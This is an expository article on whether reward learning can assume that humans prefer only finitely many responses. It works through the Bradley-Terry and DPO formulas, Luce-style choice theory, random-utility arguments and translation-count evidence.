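# Do humans prefer only finitely many responses? The finite-support assumption in reward learning

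## Rewards, preferences and the infinite space of responses

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to infer a number, the reward, that measures how good each possible output of a system is. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely on it heavily. A user gives the model a *prompt*, written $x$, and the model returns a *response*, written $y$. Both are sequences of *tokens*, which are words or word fragments. For most prompts nobody can write down a formula for what makes a response good, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and fit a reward to the answers. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

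Any prompt has infinitely many possible responses, and people will only ever compare a tiny number of them. Some theoretical work relies on the finite-support assumption, that humans would only ever prefer a finite, though perhaps enormous, set of responses. Whether this is reasonable depends on how reward learning turns comparisons into rewards.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the usual set-up, a person reads a prompt with two responses side by side and marks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this works as well as it does because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Researchers commonly discard the grades before training and keep only the winner.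 This leaves a list of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses, among other data, a set from Anthropic of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one such pair.

A chosen response was preferred to the alternative on the screen, but as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. So the data directly show only which of two responses is better, not which is the best of all possible responses.

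The *reward model* turns these verdicts into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, researchers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

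$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. Then the first wins with probability $e/(e+1) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The model therefore leaves room for disagreement and carelessness: the worse response sometimes wins, and it wins more often when the gap is small.

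This is a fairly strong modelling choice. Each response gets one number, so the model cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question why the formula, which comes from the study of games between many players, should yield usable rewards when people compare so few of the possible responses. They then prove a convergence rate for reward models of this type built on neural networks. Bradley-Terry remains the standard choice in practice.

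Developers fit the reward model by *maximum likelihood*: they look for the parameter values under which the observed choices are most probable. Take a single pair of responses that 100 people judge, and let 73 of them choose the first. If the reward gap is $d$, the probability of that record is proportional to $\sigma(d)^{73}(1-\sigma(d))^{27}$. The expression peaks where $\sigma(d) = 0.73$, which means $d = \log(73/27) \approx 0.99$. That value is the maximum likelihood estimate (the abbreviation MLE stands for the estimator). Real datasets rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair. They contain one verdict on each of many pairs, and a single set of parameters $\theta$ has to account for all of them. Training then minimises the average of

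$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, which amounts to the same thing as maximising the likelihood. If the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, that pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

These formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, and the constant may vary from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by some $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Comparison data cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, so a score of 7 for an answer about cooking and 3 for an answer about tax law does not show which answer is better. When theorists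 ask whether data determine "the" reward, they mean the reward up to such an $f(x)$.

### From a reward to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every response: it gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability under the model in training. Training starts from a model that already writes passable answers, typically because developers have shown it good examples, and they keep a frozen copy of that starting point. The frozen copy is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, RLHF then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

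$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses the model generates. The second is a penalty for straying from the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its price. The penalty uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

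The KL divergence is the average, over responses generated by the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become since the start of training. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may come to produce only a single high-scoring answer.

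This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before 2023:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one. The total $Z(x)$ is the *normaliser*, or partition function. The proof takes a few lines. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

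$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi = \pi^*$.

To see the trade-off, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model produces each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The weights are $0.5e \approx 1.36$ and $0.5$, so $Z(x) \approx 1.86$ and the trained model should give the better response 73% of the time. This matches the earlier 73% because $\beta = 1$ and the reference model produces both responses equally often. The expected reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, for a net value of 0.62. The untrained model would score 0.50, and always giving the better response would score only 0.31, because the penalty rises to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov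 and colleagues, the penalty has a tenth of the weight and the share of the better response rises above 99.99%.

The result also depends on the reference model. If $\beta = 1$ again but the reference model produces the better response just 1% of the time, training raises that to only 2.7%.

### Direct preference optimization

With real language models the difficulty is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it by reading the solution backwards. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best model for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

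$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores anything that depends on the prompt alone. When two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison, the term cancels. What is left is the *log-ratio reward*,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y), \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

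where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. It measures how much more probable the response has become relative to the reference model. In the first toy case, the better response went from 50% to 73%, so its log-ratio reward is 0.38. The worse one fell from 50% to 27%, which gives −0.62. The gap is exactly 1, as it should be, and both values lie 0.62 below the true rewards of 1 and 0. That shift is $\log Z(x)$.

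*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts the log-ratio reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The loss shrinks as the ratio $\rho_\theta$ of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the update is larger for pairs that the current log-ratio rewards rank wrongly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) classes DPO with the contrastive methods, which learn by widening the gap between the scores of a good and a bad example. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the language model during training. This simpler procedure did not reduce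 quality in the original tests. On summaries of forum posts, DPO's output beat the dataset's reference summaries in about 61% of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method.

In DPO, the trained model is the reward model, so a theoretical question about estimating rewards becomes one about the probabilities of responses. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, describe the task of RLHF as adjusting the language model until its log-ratio reward equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had proved that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member with the log-ratio form. Their proof requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ to be greater than zero for every response $y$ in a very large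 set.

### Spreading probability over an infinite set

A language model has a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 responses of length one, 2.5 billion of length two, and about $10^{47}$ of length ten. Length has no limit, so there are infinitely many possible responses. Hong and colleagues count every sequence, however unlikely it is as an answer to the prompt, and most are gibberish. The infinity is an idealisation, since any real system has a maximum length, but a cap hardly makes the set manageable when there are $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this issue. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), for example, deals mostly with problems that have finitely many situations and actions.

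The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability greater than zero. For an ordinary die, the support is the six numbers. A distribution over infinitely many responses has finite support if it gives all but a handful of them zero probability. It can also have infinite support. For example, if the first response has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, every response has a positive probability and the total is still one. But infinitely many responses can't all have the same probability, because the total would be infinite if that probability were positive, however small, and zero if it were zero.

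Ordinary language models have the larger kind of support, because at each step they give every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, and so every finite response has a positive probability too. This lets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ meet the condition in the proof. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit, because the reference model's probabilities add up to at most one.

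Hong and colleagues define a second distribution over the same infinite set, $p(y|x)$, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to every other possible response. This differs from $\pi(y|x)$, which measures how often a model writes $y$. A model may give a random string of tokens a tiny probability simply because of how it computes, but it is much less clear that any person would ever rank such a string above every alternative. The values of $p(y|x)$ must add up to one over the whole infinite set, but that requirement leaves open which responses have nonzero probability.

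## What the assumption says and why it is made

In symbols, the preference distribution of Hong and colleagues gives the probability of winning a very demanding contest:

$$p(y|x) = P\big(y \succ y' \text{ for all } y' \neq y \mid x\big).$$

Because one response faces infinitely many others, they call their model the *Infinite Preference Model*. It makes the probability of winning this contest proportional to the exponential of the reward. Dividing by the total over the whole response space gives

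$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

Suppose only three responses have any chance, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so they come out best 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The odds between any two of them are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Models of this shape are *energy-based models*, a name that comes from physics, where states of high energy are improbable. The negative of the reward plays the part of the energy. Earlier theoretical work on RLHF had used the same formula to show that the procedure amounts to a kind of Bayesian inference. Hong and colleagues want to fit it to data.

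### The two assumptions

The formula gives probabilities only if the sum in the denominator is a finite number. In the appendix to the preprint of their paper, Hong and colleagues secure this with two assumptions, which they call mild:

- **Assumption B.1.** The preferred set $D(x) = \{y : p(y|x) > 0\}$ is finite.
- **Assumption B.2.** $r(x,y) \to -\infty$ for any $y$ outside $D(x)$, and $r(x,y) < +\infty$ for any $y$ inside it.

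The paper paraphrases the assumption as "humans will only possibly prefer a finite set of responses". It stresses that infinitely many responses still lie outside $D(x)$, and that $D(x)$ itself may be very large. It also presents the pair of assumptions as one of many sufficient ways to make the sum finite. Rewards that fall quickly enough across an infinite preferred set would also work.

The arrow in B.2 is odd because a single response has a single reward, which cannot tend to anything. To fit the rest of the model, B.2 must mean that the reward outside $D(x)$ *equals* minus infinity. Even a reward of minus one million has a positive exponential, so it would give the response a positive probability and put it inside $D(x)$. Read this way, B.2 adds little to B.1, because the formula already implies that a response with zero probability has a reward of minus infinity. The denominator then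 has $K$ positive terms, where $K$ is the size of $D(x)$, and infinitely many zeros.

Hong and colleagues revised the abstract for the version published at ICML in 2025. They dropped a claim that the error of their practical training method vanishes as the number of rejected examples grows, but kept the claim that the model always has a unique maximum likelihood estimator. That claim presupposes a finite sum, so it requires B.1 and B.2 or some substitute.

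### Why an infinite response space causes trouble

If infinitely many responses have rewards above some floor, however low, their total weight is infinite. For example, suppose each of infinitely many nonsense strings has reward −50. Each string has weight $e^{-50}$, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and infinitely many of these add up to infinity. A good answer with reward 10 has weight $e^{10}$, about 22,026, so its share of the total is zero.

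Limiting the length of responses does not help much, because the problem already arises in a very large finite space, although an infinite space makes it absolute. If nearly all of the $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens are nonsense with reward −50, their combined weight is about $2 \times 10^{25}$, and the good answer comes out best about once in $10^{21}$ contests. For the combined weight of the nonsense to fall to that of the good answer, each nonsense response would need a reward of about −98.

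The sum in the Infinite Preference Model counts every string of tokens once, whereas the normaliser $Z(x)$ in the solution to the RLHF problem weights each response by its probability under the reference model.

*Random utility*, the economists' account of where the exponential formula comes from, explains what goes wrong. Each time a person judges, response $y$ has a utility

$$u_y = r(x,y) + \varepsilon_y,$$

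where $\varepsilon_y$ is random noise, and the person picks the response with the highest utility. The formula follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution (also called type I extreme value), for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) gives this interpretation for choices between two options. Hong and colleagues do not use it, but extending it to the whole response space takes only a few lines.

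Write $S = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)}$ for the sum in the denominator. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that every utility is at most $t$ is a product:

$$P\Big(\max_y u_y \le t\Big) = \prod_y \exp\!\big(-e^{r(x,y)-t}\big) = \exp\!\big(-S e^{-t}\big).$$

If $S$ is finite, this rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ grows, and there is a highest utility. The probability that $y$ has it comes from multiplying the density of $u_y$ at $t$ by the probability that all the other utilities are lower, and adding up over $t$:

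$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r(x,y)-t} \exp\!\big(-S e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{S}.$$

This is the Infinite Preference Model. If $S$ is infinite, however, the probability that all utilities stay below $t$ is zero for every $t$. For any response, another has a higher utility, so no response is best and $p(y|x) = 0$ for all of them. The preferred set is then empty and therefore finite, so this case technically satisfies B.1. Only the requirement that the probabilities add up to one excludes it.

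Each string of tokens gets its own random noise term. A noise term above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 draws, but among $10^{47}$ draws the largest is typically around 108. The nonsense string with the largest noise term therefore reaches a utility of about 58 despite its reward of −50, while the good answer usually stays near 10. With infinitely many strings, there is no limit to how large the noise terms can get.

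Comparisons between two responses have none of these difficulties. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ however many other responses exist, so the Bradley-Terry model can define it without the finite-support assumption. The difficulties arise only when one response has to beat all the others at once, and they also depend on the noise being independent across responses. That independence is hard to believe when there are so many responses. Someone who glances at pages of random characters does not make a separate error about each page and occasionally overrate one enormously.

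### What "preferred" means

"Prefer" has several ordinary senses, and the paraphrase of B.1 is ambiguous between them. For the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", there might be one answer that some reader would pick over every possible alternative. Many more answers are acceptable because they give a correct time and satisfy the reader. Still more would win at least one comparison. For example, a reader would pick "Until it is done", though it is a poor answer, over a string of random letters.

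The formal assumption concerns only the responses that are best overall. The set of responses preferred in at least one comparison is infinite if rewards are finite, because the Bradley-Terry model then gives each response a positive chance against every other. This set can be infinite even for a person who makes no errors. If someone always prefers the shorter of two nonsense strings, each string beats infinitely many longer ones. The set of acceptable responses may also be infinite. A reader who accepts an answer may still accept it with one harmless remark added, and then another, without ever thinking the longer version is the best.

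Hong and colleagues also use B.1 to justify treating the chosen responses in a dataset as approximate draws from $p(y|x)$. A chosen response has only won a comparison, which is weak evidence of its quality. They argue that although it may not be the best response, only finitely many could be better, while it beats the rejected response and infinitely many arbitrary strings of tokens.

That argument is based on the number of better responses when it should be based on their probabilities. The finiteness of the set doesn't by itself limit the error, because the set may contain $10^{40}$ responses and hold practically all the probability. If both responses on the screen are mediocre, the preferred one may well have $p(y|x) = 0$ and lie outside $D(x)$.

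### Disagreement and noise

A probability of 60% that a response is the best can arise in two ways. Sixty people in a hundred may be sure that it is the best, while the other forty are sure that another response is. Or a single person may be unsure and pick it six times out of ten. The definition of $p(y|x)$ covers both cases, but they have very different consequences for $D(x)$.

If the probability comes only from disagreement, a finite preferred set is easy to accept, because each person has at most one favourite and a million people have at most a million. But the exponential formula then fails. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C in that order and 40% rank them C, B, A. Nobody ranks B first, so $p(B|x) = 0$ and the model has to give B, everyone's second choice, a reward of minus infinity, the same as it would give gibberish. B should then lose every comparison with A or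 C, but 40% of people prefer B to A and 60% prefer B to C.

If the probability comes from noise within one person's judgement, the random-utility argument justifies the exponential formula but not the finite set. Gumbel noise has no upper limit, so when $S$ is finite, every response with a finite reward is occasionally judged the best. A response can have zero probability only if its reward is minus infinity, and it is hard to say why a mediocre answer would be infinitely bad.

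In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use a closely related idea, the "implicit preference distribution" $p^*$ of an annotator, a person who judges responses for a dataset. They suppose that the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p^*(y)/(p^*(y) + p^*(y'))$. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward then amounts to estimating $p^*$. In a simulation, they drew 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10, generated choices between them using a distribution with two humps, and trained a small neural network on the choices. The exponential of the network's reward, rescaled to total one, closely reproduced both humps. They do not require $p^*$ to have finite support, and in this example its support is a whole interval. They also warn that such methods may have trouble learning from annotators with diverse viewpoints,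 as the example of A, B and C would suggest.

### Zero probabilities in choice theory

Economists and psychologists have dealt with options that nobody chooses for decades, mostly in work that starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce. In 1959 he derived the exponential formula from two conditions. Write $p(a, A)$ for the probability that a person chooses $a$ from a *menu* $A$, a finite set of available options. *Positivity* requires that each option has some chance against any single rival. The *Choice Axiom* requires that

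$$p(a, A) = p(a, B)\, p(B, A)$$

whenever $a$ belongs to $B$ and $B$ is part of $A$. The chance of choosing coffee from a menu of drinks must equal the chance of choosing some hot drink, times the chance of choosing coffee from the hot drinks alone. It follows that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Luce proved that the two conditions hold together exactly when each option has a number $\alpha(a)$ such that $p(a, A) = e^{\alpha(a)} / \sum_{b \in A} e^{\alpha(b)}$. Every option on every menu then has a positive probability.

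B.2 allows for zeros in the obvious way, by setting some weights $e^{\alpha}$ to zero. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) explains why this works badly. Alice likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. Offered wine or beer, she usually takes wine but sometimes beer. Offered beer or soda, she sometimes takes soda. Offered wine or soda, she always takes wine. In Luce's model, always taking wine over soda means that soda has a weight of zero, so she should never take soda from any menu, but she sometimes takes it over beer.

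In the general Luce model, a rule first selects which options on the menu have any chance of being chosen, and Luce's formula then distributes probability among them. The rule may be arbitrary, or it may remove every option that a better one *dominates*. In one version, an option is removed when the weight of the best option is more than a fixed multiple of its own. If wine, beer and soda have weights 9, 3 and 1 and the multiple is 5, wine beats beer 75% of the time and beer beats soda 75% of the time, but wine always beats soda because 9 is more than five times 1. Soda still has a positive weight, and it gets zero probability only when wine is on the menu.

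Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules* that Luce himself allowed for zero probabilities in 1959. Under Luce's full axiom, removing an option that is certain to lose some pairwise choice leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. One of his examples is a gamble with a smaller chance of the same prize as another gamble. For language models, the corresponding case might be a good answer and the same answer with a spelling mistake added.

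Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, asked what remains if one keeps the product form of the Choice Axiom for all menus and simply drops positivity. They proved that the axiom holds exactly when choice has two stages:

$$p(a, A) = \frac{w(a)}{\sum_{c \in \Gamma(A)} w(c)} \ \text{ for } a \text{ in } \Gamma(A), \qquad p(a, A) = 0 \ \text{ for every other option.}$$

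Here $w(a)$ is the weight $e^{\alpha(a)}$, and $\Gamma(A)$ is the set of options in $A$ that are best according to a consistent ranking with ties. The person first finds $\Gamma(A)$, and chance then breaks any tie within it. If there are countably many options, as with finite strings of tokens, a utility $u$ represents the ranking, and $\Gamma(A)$ contains the options in $A$ with the highest $u$. The value of $\alpha$ does not affect which options are in $\Gamma(A)$.

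This form is stricter than Echenique and Saito's. It excludes Alice because it requires wine and soda to share a class if wine and beer share one and beer and soda share one. She also violates the product rule. From the full menu, she never takes soda but has a positive chance of taking one of the pair, beer or soda. When offered only that pair, she has a positive chance of taking soda.

### Zeros as the limit of small noise

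Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect their two stages with random utility. They multiply the Gumbel noise by a factor $\lambda$ and let $\lambda$ shrink towards zero. Differences in $u$ then decide every choice between classes, and $\alpha$, which enters as a bias in the noise, decides only between options that tie on $u$. An exact zero represents a probability that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks.

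For a large finite menu this can happen quickly. In the earlier example, with $10^{47}$ strings of nonsense at −50 and a good answer at 10, the good answer almost never came out best. With half the noise, it comes out best more than 99.999% of the time, because the gap of 60 now counts as 120, which exceeds the advantage of 108 that the nonsense gets from having so many strings. But with infinitely many strings of nonsense, the sum is infinite at every positive level of noise, so no reduction is enough. One has to remove the nonsense or cap the response length before letting the noise go to zero.

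Bounded noise avoids the difficulty. When the possible values of $u$ are separated by gaps, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues construct such noise and scale it so that no option can overtake one from a higher class. They do this for finite menus, but the same construction would work on the whole response space if the top class were finite. Every response could then have a finite utility and $D(x)$ would still be finite. However, comparisons across classes would become certain, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse response some chance of being chosen at any finite utility gap.

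### What this implies for the preferred set

On the two-stage account, $D(x)$ is the top class of the entire response space, and a response outside it always loses to a better one. This is a much weaker claim than saying the response is infinitely bad, because if the top class were removed, the next class would get all the probability.

A single reward with the value minus infinity cannot express this, because it puts every lower class on the same level. It also leaves the Bradley-Terry probability undefined when both responses are outside $D(x)$, because subtracting minus infinity from itself is undefined. Such comparisons may be the normal case. If $D(x)$ contains only responses that somebody would rank above every conceivable alternative, many pairs in a real dataset will contain no member of it, and annotators can easily choose between the two responses. The two-stage formula handles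 these pairs because it gives each response two numbers, $u$ for its class and $\alpha$ for its weight within the class.

A response may also have zero probability for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) interprets the first stage of the general Luce model in two ways: a person may eliminate inferior options, or may pay attention to only some of the menu. When the response space is infinite, nobody can consider every response. *An Exponential Model for Infinite Rankings* observes that people ranking many items typically list only a few favourites, and may not examine the rest or know how many there are. If $D(x)$ is finite only because people consider finitely many responses, an excellent answer that nobody has thought of lies outside $D(x)$. Assigning that answer a reward of minus infinity would be a mistake, since people might choose it as soon as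 they saw it.

Horan mentions a third possibility, that the observer has too little data. A response that never wins in 10,000 comparisons may have no chance of winning or a chance of one in 100,000. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry model can be very sensitive to differences of this size. Suppose response $k$ beats $j$ only 2% of the time. If $i$ beats $k$ 99.99% of the time, the model implies that $i$ beats $j$ 99.5% of the time. If $i$ beats $k$ 98.01% of the time, the model implies that $i$ beats $j$ only about 50% of the time. Treating a rare win as impossible can therefore greatly change predictions about other pairs.

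This theory does not imply that $D(x)$ is finite. Luce and his successors define menus as finite, so only finitely many options on a menu can have a positive probability of being chosen, even when the universe of options is infinite. Over the whole response space, the top class may be infinite, in which case the weights within it must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The top class may also be empty, as it is for a reader who always prefers the story with one more chapter. The axioms allow both cases, so B.1 is a further claim about what people want from a response.

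## How large the set of preferred responses is

Choice theory doesn't determine whether the preferred set $D(x)$ is finite, so an argument for B.1 has to rest on facts about readers and prompts. Those facts are easier to judge if we restate B.1 as a claim about length.

### A limit on length

With a finite vocabulary, a set of responses is finite exactly when there is a limit on how long its members are. One direction is immediate, because a finite set has a longest member. For the other, suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and no response in the set has more than $\ell$. There are $V^i$ sequences of length $i$, so the set has at most

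$$\sum_{i=0}^{\ell} V^i = \frac{V^{\ell+1}-1}{V-1} < V^{\ell+1}$$

members. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, use this count to bound the number of examples that a language learner needs.

The equivalence applies directly to Hong and colleagues' assumption, B.1, although they do not state it in terms of length. B.1 holds if and only if every prompt $x$ has some length $L(x)$ beyond which no response is anyone's favourite. No single limit has to work for every prompt.

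Synonyms, spelling variants and changes of word order can therefore make $D(x)$ enormous, but not infinite, as long as response length stays bounded. If $D(x)$ is infinite, then for any length, even a billion tokens, some preferred responses are longer.

Finite automata show how a simple rule can admit infinitely many answers. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one token at a time, moves from state to state, and then accepts or rejects the string. As Butoi and Cotterell note, automata that accept only finitely many strings have no cycles. If an automaton with 500 states accepts a string of 500 tokens, it must visit some state twice while reading it, and repeating that cycle any number of times gives infinitely many other accepted strings. A rule such as "a recipe, followed by any number of tips" contains such a cycle.

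### Reasons to expect a limit

Someone who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would read about seven billion words. If a person has to finish a response before it can be their favourite, no favourite can be longer than that. People usually lose patience much sooner, but B.1 needs only some limit on length.

However, people do not always judge a response by reading it. An operating system can have tens of millions of lines of code, and its users prefer it to another because they have tried both, reading almost none of the code. For such responses, the limit must come from the machines that store and run them.

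Deployed language models also stop at some maximum length. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by defining a message as ending either at a special character or at a length cap. A cap makes B.1 true whatever people prefer, because it makes the whole response space finite. Raising the cap is a more informative test. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens should not change anyone's favourite answer about eggs, but if the request is for as many digits of pi as possible, the favourite answer gets longer each time the cap is raised.

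Because each person has at most one favourite, as noted earlier, $D(x)$ has no more members than there are people, about eight billion. This bound is far smaller than any that comes from a realistic cap on length. Even if everyone switched favourites a thousand times in a lifetime, the bound would be about eight trillion. This argument requires no cap on length, but one follows from it, since one of the finitely many favourites must be the longest.

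The weak point of this argument is its choice of population. Hong and colleagues write about what humans might "possibly" prefer, which suggests that $p(y|x)$ also covers people who do not exist yet, or existing people in moods they never happen to be in. A headcount gives no bound for these, so the bound has to come from limits on what any person could read or use. The argument also requires each person to have a single favourite, because someone who likes two answers equally best has no response that beats all the others. And as the example of A, B and C showed, the exponential formula can fail when all the randomness comes from disagreement between people with fixed rankings.

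### Reasons to doubt it

The request for digits of pi has no best answer, because every list is worse than a longer one. $D(x)$ is therefore empty, and the Infinite Preference Model does not apply.

Even with diminishing returns, there may be no best response. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied language models' answers are, assumes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability 0.8. If we apply the same idea to a list, the $n$th item is worth $0.8^{n-1}$ to the reader. The total value can never exceed 5, but each extra item still adds a little, so no list is best. If reading each item also takes time worth 0.01 to the reader, the 21st item is worth including because its value is 0.0115, but the 22nd is not because its value is 0.0092. The best list then has 21 items. B.1 therefore requires that the burden of extra length eventually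 exceeds its benefit. That seems right for text that people read, but it is doubtful for output that goes straight into another program.

Programs and proofs raise a different problem, because anyone can lengthen them without limit and keep them correct, for instance by adding comments or unused lemmas. But this makes $D(x)$ infinite only if readers sometimes like the padded versions best, and a reader with even a slight preference for brevity never will.

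Someone who judges a program only by whether it passes its tests will rate all the passing versions equally. There are infinitely many such versions, and they can't all have the same probability, so some must be more likely than others for reasons unrelated to the tests.

The most general objection is that the noise in the random-utility model is unbounded, so any response with a finite reward, however long, is occasionally the favourite. An approximate version of the assumption still holds, and it requires only that the responses' probabilities of being the favourite add up to one. When these probabilities are added from largest to smallest, the running sum passes 99.9% after finitely many steps, so some finite set of responses holds 99.9% of the probability. For example, if the chance that the favourite has more than $\ell$ tokens halves with every 100 tokens, only one favourite in 1,024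 is longer than 1,000 tokens. For practical purposes, the size of this set matters much more than whether it is finite.

### How many responses are acceptable

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and responses capped at 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5107}$ possible responses, because each additional token multiplies the number by 128,000, or about $10^{5.107}$.

The best count of acceptable responses comes from machine translation. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) wanted to know how many correct English translations an ordinary sentence has. They built a tool in which annotators type the alternatives for a short phrase, save them as a card, and combine cards into longer phrases. For the Spanish *el primer ministro italiano*, one card lists alternatives such as "prime minister", "PM" and "premier", and a larger card includes "the Italian prime minister" and "the prime minister of Italy".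 Because the numbers of alternatives multiply when cards are combined, an annotator can describe billions of translations in a few hours.

Annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences with an average length of 24 words. Some were native speakers of the source language. Others were native English speakers who started from a good English translation, and some of these could also consult three more human translations. The median number of translations per sentence was:

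| Who built the network | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One native speaker of the source language | $7.7 \times 10^5$ | $1.0 \times 10^5$ |
| One English speaker with one translation | $1.4 \times 10^8$ | $1.7 \times 10^8$ |
| One English speaker with four translations | $5.9 \times 10^8$ | $7.8 \times 10^9$ |
| All annotators, combined phrase by phrase | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{11}$ |

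Together, these figures give about three choices per word. If the choices in different sentences are independent, a passage of ten such sentences has around $10^{113}$ acceptable translations, all with the same meaning. These are a tiny fraction of all strings of the same length, but still far too many to list.

Some of the translations in the networks are wrong. Dreyer and Marcu took four human and five machine translations of each sentence, found the closest match to each in the networks, and showed the resulting 1,836 matches to three English speakers. For 90% of the matches, at least one speaker judged the translation grammatical. The rate might be lower for translations picked at random from a network, since these matches were the closest to real translations.

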